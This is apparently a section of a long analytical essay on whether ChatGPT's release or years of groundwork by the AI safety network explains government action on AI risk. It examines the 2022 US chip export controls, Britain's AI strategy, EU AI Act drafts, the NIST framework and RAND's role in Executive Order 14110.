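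The letter came so soon after GPT-4 that monthly counts cannot separate the two. Both preceded a burst of activity in Washington. Schumer's office announced in April that he had circulated a framework for regulating AI, and hearings followed in mid-May, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). The extinction statement came after these hearings, so it cannot have caused them.

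The statement probably mattered more in Britain. ITPro Today described policymakers as panicked when Sunak announced his summit in June, days after the statement. But governments rarely settle on an international summit within days, so the statement may have affected how Sunak presented the meeting more than whether he held it.

The subjects of American measures changed over the same months. A bill introduced on 22 March, the day of the pause letter, would have confirmed the Defense Department's authority to buy AI tools for cyber-defence. Another, from May, proposed AI training for federal managers. In July, after both letters, senators proposed a study of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release. This order could mean that ChatGPT started the rush and the letters shifted its focus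 towards catastrophic risks, or that measures on harder subjects took longer to prepare.

The letters also depended on the products. The pause letter asked laboratories not to go beyond GPT-4, and far fewer people would have understood that request if they had never used a chatbot. So even if the letters had a large effect, much of it was also due to ChatGPT. A supporter of the groundwork account can reply that the letters were also necessary, because most people who used ChatGPT to write an email would not have concluded that it might lead to human extinction.

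### The complaint that nobody was ready

In mid-2023, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, by a longtime reader of LessWrong, asked why people who had predicted dangerous AI for so long had prepared so little for the day when others would listen, and why there were no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon". The writer thought twenty years had been long enough to train a generation of sympathisers and place them in policy jobs, as the Federalist Society had done with conservative lawyers. A few months later, Politico reported that something similar existed and presented it as a scandal.

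Many of those who replied accepted part of the complaint. They gave several reasons:

- There were too few people. A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, recalled that around 2019 colleagues expected a public fight between AI ethics and AI safety. They had ideas for preventing it, such as visits to each other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out.
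- Many had expected the wrong kind of breakthrough. In the early 2000s the usual scenario was a brilliant programmer building AI in a basement, and public policy would have been little use against that.
- Some disliked persuasion. A 2022 contest for short, convincing arguments about AI risk was controversial on LessWrong because it seemed too political.
- The change was too sudden. One researcher at an AI company had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people came to agree, and regretted that it had no "huge asks" ready.

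That regret is a problem for the groundwork account, because Kingdon's policy windows favour people who have proposals ready. Others in the network had already been uneasy about this. One sceptic disliked how effective altruists sought positions of power between about 2018 and 2021, apparently without knowing what they would do with them.

Someone else later argued that, before ChatGPT, people who expected doom had been far too pessimistic about governments. The sceptic did not fully agree, replying that nobody yet knew how much pessimism was right and that governments might well adopt measures that made the danger worse. But the sceptic admitted wrongly assuming that nothing would alarm people enough to interrupt business as usual, since some developments had alarmed a good number of people and changed the situation. This admission gives the ChatGPT account some support because it comes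 from someone who had not expected such a shock.

The complaint is weaker evidence about Washington than about LessWrong. One person who had worked in Washington for about eighteen months replied that many people in AI policy did not spend time on the site. This person knew ten to twenty of them fairly well and had met about a hundred more, most of whom had started before 2022 and held ordinary jobs in think tanks or government. They tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 percent, compared with 30 percent or more on LessWrong, so they cared more about policies that would help even if no such catastrophe happened. They were especially interested in restricting China's supply of AI chips. Politico also found that by April 2023 RAND's Jeff Alstott was showing congressional staff a licensing plan, which was a large request.

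One commenter rejected the complaint and argued that existential risk had become a respectable concern "obviously" because of twenty years of groundwork. The commenter cited the prominent signatories of the extinction statement and the British government's spending on AI safety. But both came after ChatGPT, and the commenter did not explain how much of this would have happened without the earlier work.

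Someone who arrived in Washington late could still be heard. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Akash got many of them by sending a mass email. Akash says that Congress had no "cached takes" on AI policy and that many staff members seemed to want to learn.

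This is good evidence for the ChatGPT account's claim about attention, because access that would once have taken years of contacts now took an email. It is weaker evidence for the claim about policy. Undecided staff may be easier to influence, and people who already had arguments could use that, but Akash's meetings do not show whether any of them did.

### From attention to a fear of extinction

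A shock can explain why governments looked at AI without explaining what they concluded about it. Research on how the media set political agendas makes a similar distinction. Bruinsma and colleagues start from a 1972 study by McCombs and Shaw, who found that news coverage strongly affects which subjects people think about but has less effect on their opinions about those subjects.

ChatGPT could have drawn attention to many different issues. A minister might have seen a helpful, well-behaved program that could save civil servants time, and held a summit on productivity. Teachers could worry about cheating, and novelists about copyright. In the week of Altman's testimony, congressional committees also held hearings on the government's own use of AI and on intellectual property. According to Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, members reconsidering a 2022 privacy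 bill now had to consider whether companies should be allowed to train AI on sensitive public data.

Sweden offers a small test of what people concluded without much prompting. Bruinsma and colleagues searched for opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three readers classified each one by whether its main argument concerned a concrete risk in the near future, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk:

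| Writers | Near-term risk | Long-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Industry | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigners and other NGOs | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Politicians | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The table reproduces the study's figures, although some rows do not add up to the study's totals for each group. Articles on near-term risks increased most after ChatGPT. No politician or computer scientist made long-term risk a main argument. One mathematician wrote four of the articles that did.

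The sample is small, and Swedish politicians may have left the subject to the EU. But ChatGPT was as easy to use in Sweden as in the UK. If using it naturally led people to think about extinction, we would expect at least a few of the politicians to have written about it. Broader evidence points the same way. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, found that journalists gave most attention to risks to society, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risk made up a small share of the coverage, though not a negligible one according to the study.

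Popular culture complicates this argument, since politicians might have learned to worry about AI from films rather than from think tanks. One commenter on the LessWrong post had found that most ordinary people already thought building a godlike AI was a terrible idea, because they had seen *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. But the films were decades old, and when Blumenthal read out Altman's words about the end of humanity, the first danger the senator suggested was unemployment.

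British officials had another reason to focus on extinction risk. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak concentrated on existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies. The G7 was already drafting a code of conduct for AI companies, and the EU was finishing its AI law. White's explanation does not cover why catastrophic risk was an option, or why Sunak thought other leaders would take it seriously.

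### Who supplied the warning

Defenders of the ChatGPT account can explain why politicians took the risk of extinction seriously without mentioning policy institutes. In their account, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio made it a respectable concern in 2023, and politicians listened because these men ran the leading companies or had founded the field. ChatGPT had made Altman famous, so he did not need a fellow in a Senate office to introduce him. A bipartisan group of House members met him the evening before the Senate hearing, according to Connecticut Public's *Capitol Hill hearings to take a closer look at guardrails* (2023).

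However, safety groups had organised both letters. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, had expected a surge of public interest before ChatGPT came out. In a reply to the LessWrong complaint, he wrote that in 2022 he had noticed well-connected people at a rich person's party growing anxious about AI. He also thought Google would soon see AI as a threat to its search engine. He cut back on technical research, began writing for wider audiences, and held back one finished paper until GPT-4 came out so that more people would read it.

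Hendrycks is the best example of preparation in this dispute. He predicted the moment, changed his work in response, and helped produce one of the most prominent warnings of 2023. Open Philanthropy helped fund his center. The famous signatories gave the statement its authority, but they might never have agreed on a single sentence if nobody had written one and asked them to sign.

Earlier safety work may also have shaped the signatories' own views. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of the safety movement, argues that the movement's ideas began in debates among academics and on the internet, then won endorsements from scientists such as Stephen Hawking and Hinton. It also argues that the movement inspired the founders of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by describing superintelligent AI as achievable and enormously powerful.

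The case for earlier influence is strongest for the company leaders. DeepMind's founders and Dario Amodei had early ties to the movement, and Altman was giving the same warning years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. Their warnings in 2023 probably drew at least partly on arguments they had been hearing, and sometimes making, for a decade.

The scientists' role is harder to judge. Hinton's endorsement shows that he came to agree with the movement about the danger, but not that the movement convinced him. He had spent his career on neural networks and could have become worried by watching what the newest ones could do. If so, the most authoritative witness changed his mind because of the technology itself, which supports the ChatGPT account.

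If the essay is right about the laboratories, earlier safety advocates helped bring about the company that released ChatGPT, so the accounts conflict less clearly. Without those advocates, language models might have arrived later and more quietly, perhaps as office software that few politicians noticed. But this would be odd support for the groundwork account, because the conferences, blogs and online arguments that reached the founders cost little and mostly predated Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, in 2015. They may have done more to put extinction on the agenda than the policy institutes that later received tens of millions of dollars.

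## What governments had done before ChatGPT

If ChatGPT's release explains how safety concerns reached government, few measures from before 30 November 2022 should show the safety network's influence. The groundwork account predicts earlier measures that people from the network proposed or helped to write. The capture account predicts these too, along with signs that donors' concerns had replaced the government's own. ChatGPT's release can't have caused a measure that predates it, but the network may have had nothing to do with that measure either. Governments had other reasons to act on AI, and concern about China was the obvious one for the most important measure, American controls on chip exports.

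### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to the chips that companies use to train large AI models. Exporters needed a licence to sell the most advanced of these to China, and officials would normally refuse it. The department also restricted China's access to the machines that make advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the policy as a landmark in US-China relations.

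Writers on the left soon credited, or blamed, people worried about AI catastrophe for the controls. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) cited public documents as evidence that longtermists had been "key players" in Biden's decision. Nine months later, the magazine's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further, saying the controls appeared to have been "carefully directed" by CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. The 2023 claim is much better supported than the 2024 one.

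Several people moved from CSET to the White House before the controls. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. He worked for Biden from March 2021 to June 2022, covering technology policy at both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the NSC's technology team. Saif Khan, who had written CSET's main papers on chips, joined the NSC staff in April 2021. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, came to the White House to work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy had listed him among CSET's staff when it announced its funding for CSET.

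In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on Buchanan's appointment in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

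Buchanan's case differs from a Horizon fellowship because the reimbursement meant that taxpayers, not a donor, paid for his work. He told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records support him on the funding, but they can't show how much CSET had shaped his views. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

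When the article also says that Trump's administration rescinded "the rule" on chip exports, it means a rule that Biden's officials issued in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that this rule set up worldwide licensing: 18 close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and Russia stayed under the strictest limits. Trump's administration rescinded it later that year but did not thereby repeal the October 2022 controls on China.

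### What CSET proposed and what the government did

People in the safety network had been writing about export controls for three years by then. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) came out in August 2019. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a CSET brief, warned of substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI. Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) pointed out that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories that could not work without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

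The fullest version of the proposal came in January 2021, when Matheny and Khan were both about to enter government. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) recommended that the three countries and their allies refuse to sell China the most advanced chipmaking equipment, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. China would then be unable to make the best chips and would have to keep importing them. As the only sellers, the democracies could watch where the chips went and refuse buyers who wanted them for nuclear weapons design, military AI or mass surveillance.

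For this to work, chip sales had to continue, because a seller has leverage only over a customer who is still buying. Khan therefore wanted governments to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". He also wanted allies to act together, and warned against acting alone where a buyer could find another supplier.

In October 2022 the US government adopted the part of CSET's most detailed proposal that dealt with equipment and rejected the part that dealt with chips. Officials would now presume that Chinese buyers should not have the best AI chips, whether they were weapons laboratories or online retailers. They also acted before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to follow. The policy's departure from the proposal on a point that the proposal treated as central is evidence against the view that CSET dictated it.

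According to a history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which relies heavily on interviews with former officials, the NSC's technology team believed that AI systems would keep improving as their developers used more computing power, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. The team also thought the old American policy of keeping chips two generations ahead of China's no longer worked. If a chip two generations old does a quarter of the work of a new one, a government willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity can get the same work done by buying four times as many.

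This belief about computing power was common in the leading AI laboratories and among safety researchers well before most of Washington had heard of it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled that he and others had held it before they joined the administration. They seem to have brought a way of thinking to the White House and worked out the policy there. Allan Dafoe had predicted in 2020 that the field would be useful in roughly this way, by having experts take part in decisions rather than by supplying detailed plans.

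### Would the controls have come anyway?

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department explained that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. None of the published reasons for the controls concerned AI escaping human control. They were security concerns that an official could hold without having heard of effective altruism.

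Officials had also been moving in this direction for years. Part of the new rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on a trade blacklist. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, four of them had been listed since February 2015, about four years before CSET opened, because of supercomputers that American officials linked to nuclear weapons work. American Moment, a conservative group, describes how the first Trump administration then used American dominance in chip tools and design software to punish particular Chinese companies. Pirate Wires, an opinionated technology outlet, complains that Trump's people began national AI policy but that Biden got the credit because of ChatGPT's timing.

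Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was the most senior advocate of the 2022 export controls. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) called him one of their architects. Three weeks before the controls took effect, he said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan, 2022). He was also encouraged by that year's sanctions on Russia, which had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

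Chhabra defended the same policy two weeks later, in a public conversation that appears in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said there was no point in restricting something that China could copy overnight or that a foreign competitor would sell instead. Chipmaking tools were a better target because they were some of the most intricate machines in the world and took years to reproduce.

Sullivan's speech came more than a year after the White House had settled its approach. The Carnegie Endowment dates that decision to the summer of 2021, when cabinet-level officials approved an internal strategy paper from the NSC technology team. So although Sullivan had no background in the safety network, he may not have been an independent source of the policy. People who had come from CSET may have persuaded him, or he may have hired them because he already agreed with them.

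Other influential people also wanted controls. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by former Google executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as a lasting influence on both the policy and the choice of officials to carry it out. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Matheny was one of the commissioners, so the commission was not fully separate from the network. The Pentagon was also worried that the Chinese military was catching up.

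Officials in the administration argued mostly about how far to go. An initial plan existed by late 2021, but the Treasury thought China would catch up regardless and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, leaned the same way. The Treasury's argument for dependence was much like Khan's reason for continuing to sell China ordinary commercial chips. Chipmakers fought the plan hard, and one NSC official called the lobbying by companies such as Nvidia a "scorched-earth campaign".

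China's furious reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 broke the deadlock. An official told the Carnegie Endowment that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". This was a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, unrelated to chatbots. Matheny had left the White House in June, but by then the plan was at least six months old.

Some tightening of chip exports was therefore very likely even without CSET. Its former staff may have brought the date forward by having a plan ready, though Pelosi's trip determined the month. They probably had the most influence on the content of the policy, which targeted the computing power behind future AI systems and not only named companies or weapons programmes. Any history based on interviews is weakened because former officials have reason to remember themselves as far-sighted, but the dates and the earlier papers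 do not depend on anyone's memory.

Whether this counts as a success for AI safety depends on the officials' motives, which were mixed. According to the Carnegie history, they wanted to win a race to artificial general intelligence. Buchanan gave a reason closer to the safety network's in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, where he called chip controls "a robustly good thing that we could do early" to buy space. Open Philanthropy had been looking for goals like that in 2020, when it was unsure whether most proposed AI policies would help or do harm. It was already paying CSET for advice on subjects that included what Open Philanthropy called "great power technology competition".

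But people disagree about whether the export controls were "robustly good." If the controls push China to build its own chip industry, or make a safety agreement between the two governments harder to reach, they could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Critics at Jacobin thought the controls had started a new cold war. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) thought the administration had got the scope and timing right, although Wolf was himself a fellow at CSET.

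The controls are the hardest part of the record for the ChatGPT account to explain. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he was proud that "some of the biggest actions" were finished "before the whole world woke up". A defender can fairly reply that ChatGPT was only meant to explain why politicians began to fear AI itself, and that their fear of China doesn't need that explanation. But this is a smaller claim than saying that earlier preparation made little difference.

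### One sentence in a British strategy

Britain's National AI Strategy, which Boris Johnson's government published in September 2021, is nearly all about investment, skills and getting businesses to use AI. But in the section on regulation, the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". A system is "non-aligned" if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The government added that such worries extended beyond the fringes of the field, and asked its Office for AI to coordinate work on assessing long-term risks.

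The sentence's vocabulary is a better clue to its origin than the worry it expresses. Many people have been afraid of robots, and Johnson had joked about "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in 2019. But in 2021 hardly anyone outside AI safety circles wrote about alignment, so someone who knew that literature must have drafted the sentence or advised the person who did.

There are several candidates, and no public record settles the matter. Three months earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, had published a report called *Future Proof*. *Future Proof*, co-written by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, called for more technical experts in government, and in the strategy the government promised to look at its own technical expertise. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, had also been reading and blogging about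 AI safety on his own for years.

Britain would certainly have published an AI strategy at about the same time without any of these people, but it would probably not have included that sentence. The sentence is also hard to connect to any action in the following year. Ministers' July 2022 plans for regulating AI left the job to existing regulators and asked them to concentrate on high risks instead of hypothetical ones. The promise came with no new institution and no budget for safety research on the scale of 2023.

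The strategy shows that Dragos Tudorache was wrong to say everyone in Britain was asleep until the pause letter of March 2023, since at least one official had already recognized the risk. But a government can acknowledge a risk in writing and then do almost nothing about it. The British example gives the ChatGPT account some of its best support, because it took something more than a written acknowledgment to make the risk a priority.

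### The EU's AI law before and after ChatGPT

The European Union comes closest to a controlled comparison because its institutions were revising the same law before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Each draft shows what negotiators were willing to require at the time.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would ban a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. Systems for purposes on a "high-risk" list, including hiring and credit decisions, would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems would face few or no duties.

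A model with no particular purpose fits badly into this scheme. Suppose a company sells a program that can write and summarise any text, and a recruitment firm turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants. The firm has created a high-risk system and must show that the system treats applicants fairly, but the firm did not choose the training data and probably cannot inspect it. The company that chose the data has no obligations under the high-risk rules because it sold a general tool.

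The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, pointed out this gap to the Commission in the summer of 2021 and lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose systems. The first result, in November 2021, looked like a defeat. Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between national governments, added an article to the draft saying that a general-purpose AI system would not fall under the law by itself, and that whoever gave it a regulated purpose would take on the duties.

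The drafts then changed as follows:

| Date | Draft | What the maker of a general-purpose system had to do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Nothing specific; duties depended on the intended purpose |
| November 2021 | Slovenian text | Nothing, unless the maker gave it a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | French text | Meet several of the high-risk requirements if the system could have high-risk uses |
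| November 2022 | Position of the national governments | Meet high-risk requirements that the Commission would adapt later; exempt if the maker ruled out all high-risk uses |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Assess and reduce risks from any "foundation model", whatever its use |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Document every general-purpose model; test the most powerful ones and reduce their risks |

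The date in the fourth row matters most because national ambassadors agreed on that text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers formally approved it on 6 December. ChatGPT therefore played no part in European governments' decision to put duties on the makers of general-purpose AI.

But the duties were weak. They would stay undefined until the Commission wrote further rules, and a company could avoid them by prohibiting high-risk uses in its instructions. After ChatGPT, Parliament dropped the link to particular uses. Under the final law, every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. The law also sets a compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its maker must test it, reduce the risks,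 protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The safety network's concerns are also much easier to recognise in the final text of the law, whose introductory passages mention help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over systems that do not act as humans intend. The debate in 2021 and 2022 had been about who should be held responsible for a biased hiring tool.

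The comparison suggests that lobbying got general-purpose AI into the law and ChatGPT made the rules strict, though both claims need some qualification. The Future of Life Institute was far from alone in wanting general-purpose AI covered. Consumer groups wanted this too, and smaller European companies did not want to carry legal duties for American models they could not inspect. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, one of the safety network's fiercest critics, signed a statement against leaving general-purpose AI out of the law. By then any careful reader could see the omission, since GPT-3 had been on sale since 2020. Negotiators would probably have noticed it without the institute, but perhaps a year later, and perhaps they would have written a weaker text.

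The drafts had already become stricter between November 2021 and November 2022, so Parliament might have continued in the same direction without ChatGPT. GPT-4 and the pause letter also came out while its members were rewriting their text, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

Large companies lobbied throughout. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. ChatGPT's success then brought new supporters and the attention that made strict rules possible, but it also created new opponents, because governments now had more to lose from such rules. By November 2023 France and Germany had promising AI companies of their own to protect, and together with Italy they nearly succeeded in replacing binding rules for the models with codes of conduct.

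The EU would have passed an AI law without either the safety network or ChatGPT, and that law would probably have covered general-purpose AI in some form. The safety network may have brought that coverage forward, and ChatGPT is the most likely reason the duties applied to the models themselves. The rules on systemic risk seem to have needed both the safety network, whose members had been thinking about such dangers, and ChatGPT, which had just shown the public what the models could do.

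### The American risk framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets technical standards, published an AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, but it had begun work on the framework before ChatGPT's release. Congress ordered the framework in a defence bill that it passed in December 2020, with a deadline of about two years. NIST asked for suggestions in July 2021 and published full drafts in March and August 2022.

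The framework is voluntary. It gives organisations a procedure for finding, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems, and lists qualities to aim for, such as reliability, security, privacy and the control of harmful bias. More than 240 organisations sent comments, including the Future of Life Institute. Advice like the institute's may be behind one passage, under which a developer should stop work if "catastrophic risks are present" until it can manage them. The rest would look much the same if nobody in the safety network had taken part. Standards agencies had been writing documents like this for decades, and NIST already had well-known frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy.

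In this case, the safety network had no visible effect on whether or when the government acted, and at most a small effect on what it wrote. ChatGPT had no visible effect on the order or the drafts, though it gave the finished document a far larger audience.

The framework is also the only one of the four measures that a legislature had ordered or passed by the time ChatGPT came out. Appointed officials wrote the chip controls, civil servants wrote the British strategy, and national diplomats wrote the early EU texts on general-purpose AI. A few well-informed people can have a large effect on such work because hardly anyone else is watching. But before November 2022, the safety network had little success in persuading elected politicians to vote for something or spend money on it.

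## Who shaped the measures of 2023

Appointed officials still drafted most AI policy in 2023, but many more people were watching them. Biden and Sunak took a personal interest, companies and campaigners asked for meetings, and reporters followed the results. This makes it harder to isolate one adviser's contribution than it is for the chip controls. The most specific claim of influence is that RAND, the think tank Jason Matheny ran, helped write Executive Order 14110.

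### What section 4 required

Section 4 of Biden's order covers safety and security, and its main legal duty is to report. According to the Federal Register text, the commerce secretary had 90 days to make companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to, give the government three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
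- who held the models' weights (the numbers that determine what a model produces) and how the holders guarded them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done about them.

NIST, the standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report whatever their own tests had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and models that might copy themselves.

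In the order, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order did not require anyone to get a licence, and section 4 gave no official the power to stop a release. A general licensing system would almost certainly have needed a vote in Congress.

Officials also had to decide which companies the duty covered. The definition of a dual-use model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training. The order therefore used a compute threshold, as the EU's law later did. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

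Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit would take about twelve days at full theoretical speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold for models, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no publicly known model above the general threshold of 10²⁶ as of February 2024, although one biological model appeared to exceed the lower limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that by April 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, two publicly available models had passed 10²⁶ and about thirty had passed 10²⁵, the limit in the EU's law.

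### Regulating by training compute

Compute appealed to people designing rules because a company planning a training run knows roughly how much it will use, so a regulator can apply the rule before the model exists. Models trained with more compute had also generally been more capable, and a high threshold left out universities and small firms, which could not afford runs that large.

The measure has obvious faults. A better training method can produce the same ability with fewer calculations, and the number of calculations doesn't show what a model was taught. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts compute as a way to pick out models that deserve closer examination and approves of the order for using it this way. On this view, crossing the line triggers a report, and officials learn about danger from the test results in it.

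A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which came out of a fellowship at GovAI, reported that training compute had grown four- or fivefold a year. If the largest model in 2023 used a fifth of the threshold, its successors would reach it in about a year. As an alternative, the paper considered a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It projected that this threshold would typically cover 14 to 16 models at a time, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising.

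The reasoning was familiar in the safety network and had already shaped the 2022 controls on China's supply of chips. The 2023 order applied it to American companies.

The exact figure of 10²⁶ had been in print since July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, gave it as an example of a possible threshold. Anderljung's co-authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed the same figure to the Senate in September. A White House official could have got the number from the paper, Alstott, a company or a colleague. It is therefore better evidence of the whole safety network's influence on the order than of RAND's, though by then the companies shared some of the network's ideas.

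### RAND's drafts and Alstott's testimony

Alstott had worked at the offices that would write the order, the White House science office and the National Security Council. Before that, he had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence agencies. His licensing plan of April 2023 was his first known attempt that year to get a rule adopted.

Alstott made his case in public on 19 September, before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), he said that existing AI models could help people without government backing carry out biological attacks. Machines for making DNA were also getting cheaper and more widespread, and he feared that a lone attacker would eventually be able to cause a pandemic. He made six recommendations, four on AI and two on genetic material. Politico's October article, *How a billionaire-backed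 network of AI advisers took over Washington*, quotes Senator Mitt Romney as saying that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Biden signed the order six weeks later. In December Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting it, and the following September Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding details. Cruz's letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, repeats Politico's main findings that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, and that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed. Cruz added his own claim that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations.

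RAND did not deny helping. According to Cruz's summary, a spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, saying that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* (2025), RAND said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided expertise and analysis at policymakers' request.

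These accounts mostly agree. A substantial written draft can end up as only an initial recommendation once officials have revised it, and Matheny could have known about the work without taking part. The accounts differ mainly over how much of RAND's text survived, and neither Politico's findings, as Cruz reports them, nor RAND's replies show how much did.

Cruz overstates the order's reach. He writes that it let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, but the reporting duty covered only potential dual-use models, and no publicly known general model had reached the threshold. He also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the letter accuses the Biden administration of planning to censor speech. But anyone can check the claim about the six recommendations.

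| Alstott recommended | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Required reports; told the Commerce Department to propose checks on foreign customers of cloud companies; set no security standard for clusters |
| Make developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft and leaks | Used the same number; made developers describe their protections but did not prescribe any |
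| Have independent assessors examine these models before and during training and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Made companies report their own test results; gave nobody power to hold back a model |
| Create a "safe harbor" in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | No clear equivalent |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage screening, including of customers; told agencies to make research funding depend on buying from sellers that follow it |
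| Screen synthesised genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered dangerous sequences in the same framework, with no minimum length |

Cruz is right about most of the subjects the order covered, including computing clusters, model security, testing and gene synthesis, but he is wrong about much of what it did with them. Alstott wanted companies to meet requirements, while the White House mostly asked them to report or encouraged them to act. The order also left out his most forceful proposal, the power to hold back an unsafe model, which he had compared to the government's review of rocket launches.

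The limits for clusters also differed. Alstott gave more than 10,000 advanced chips as an example. The best training chip widely sold in 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so 10,000 of them would reach about 10¹⁹. The order's limit was ten times higher, though the gap is about half as large if measured with faster, less precise arithmetic. Somebody at the White House either took this number from a different source or changed RAND's.

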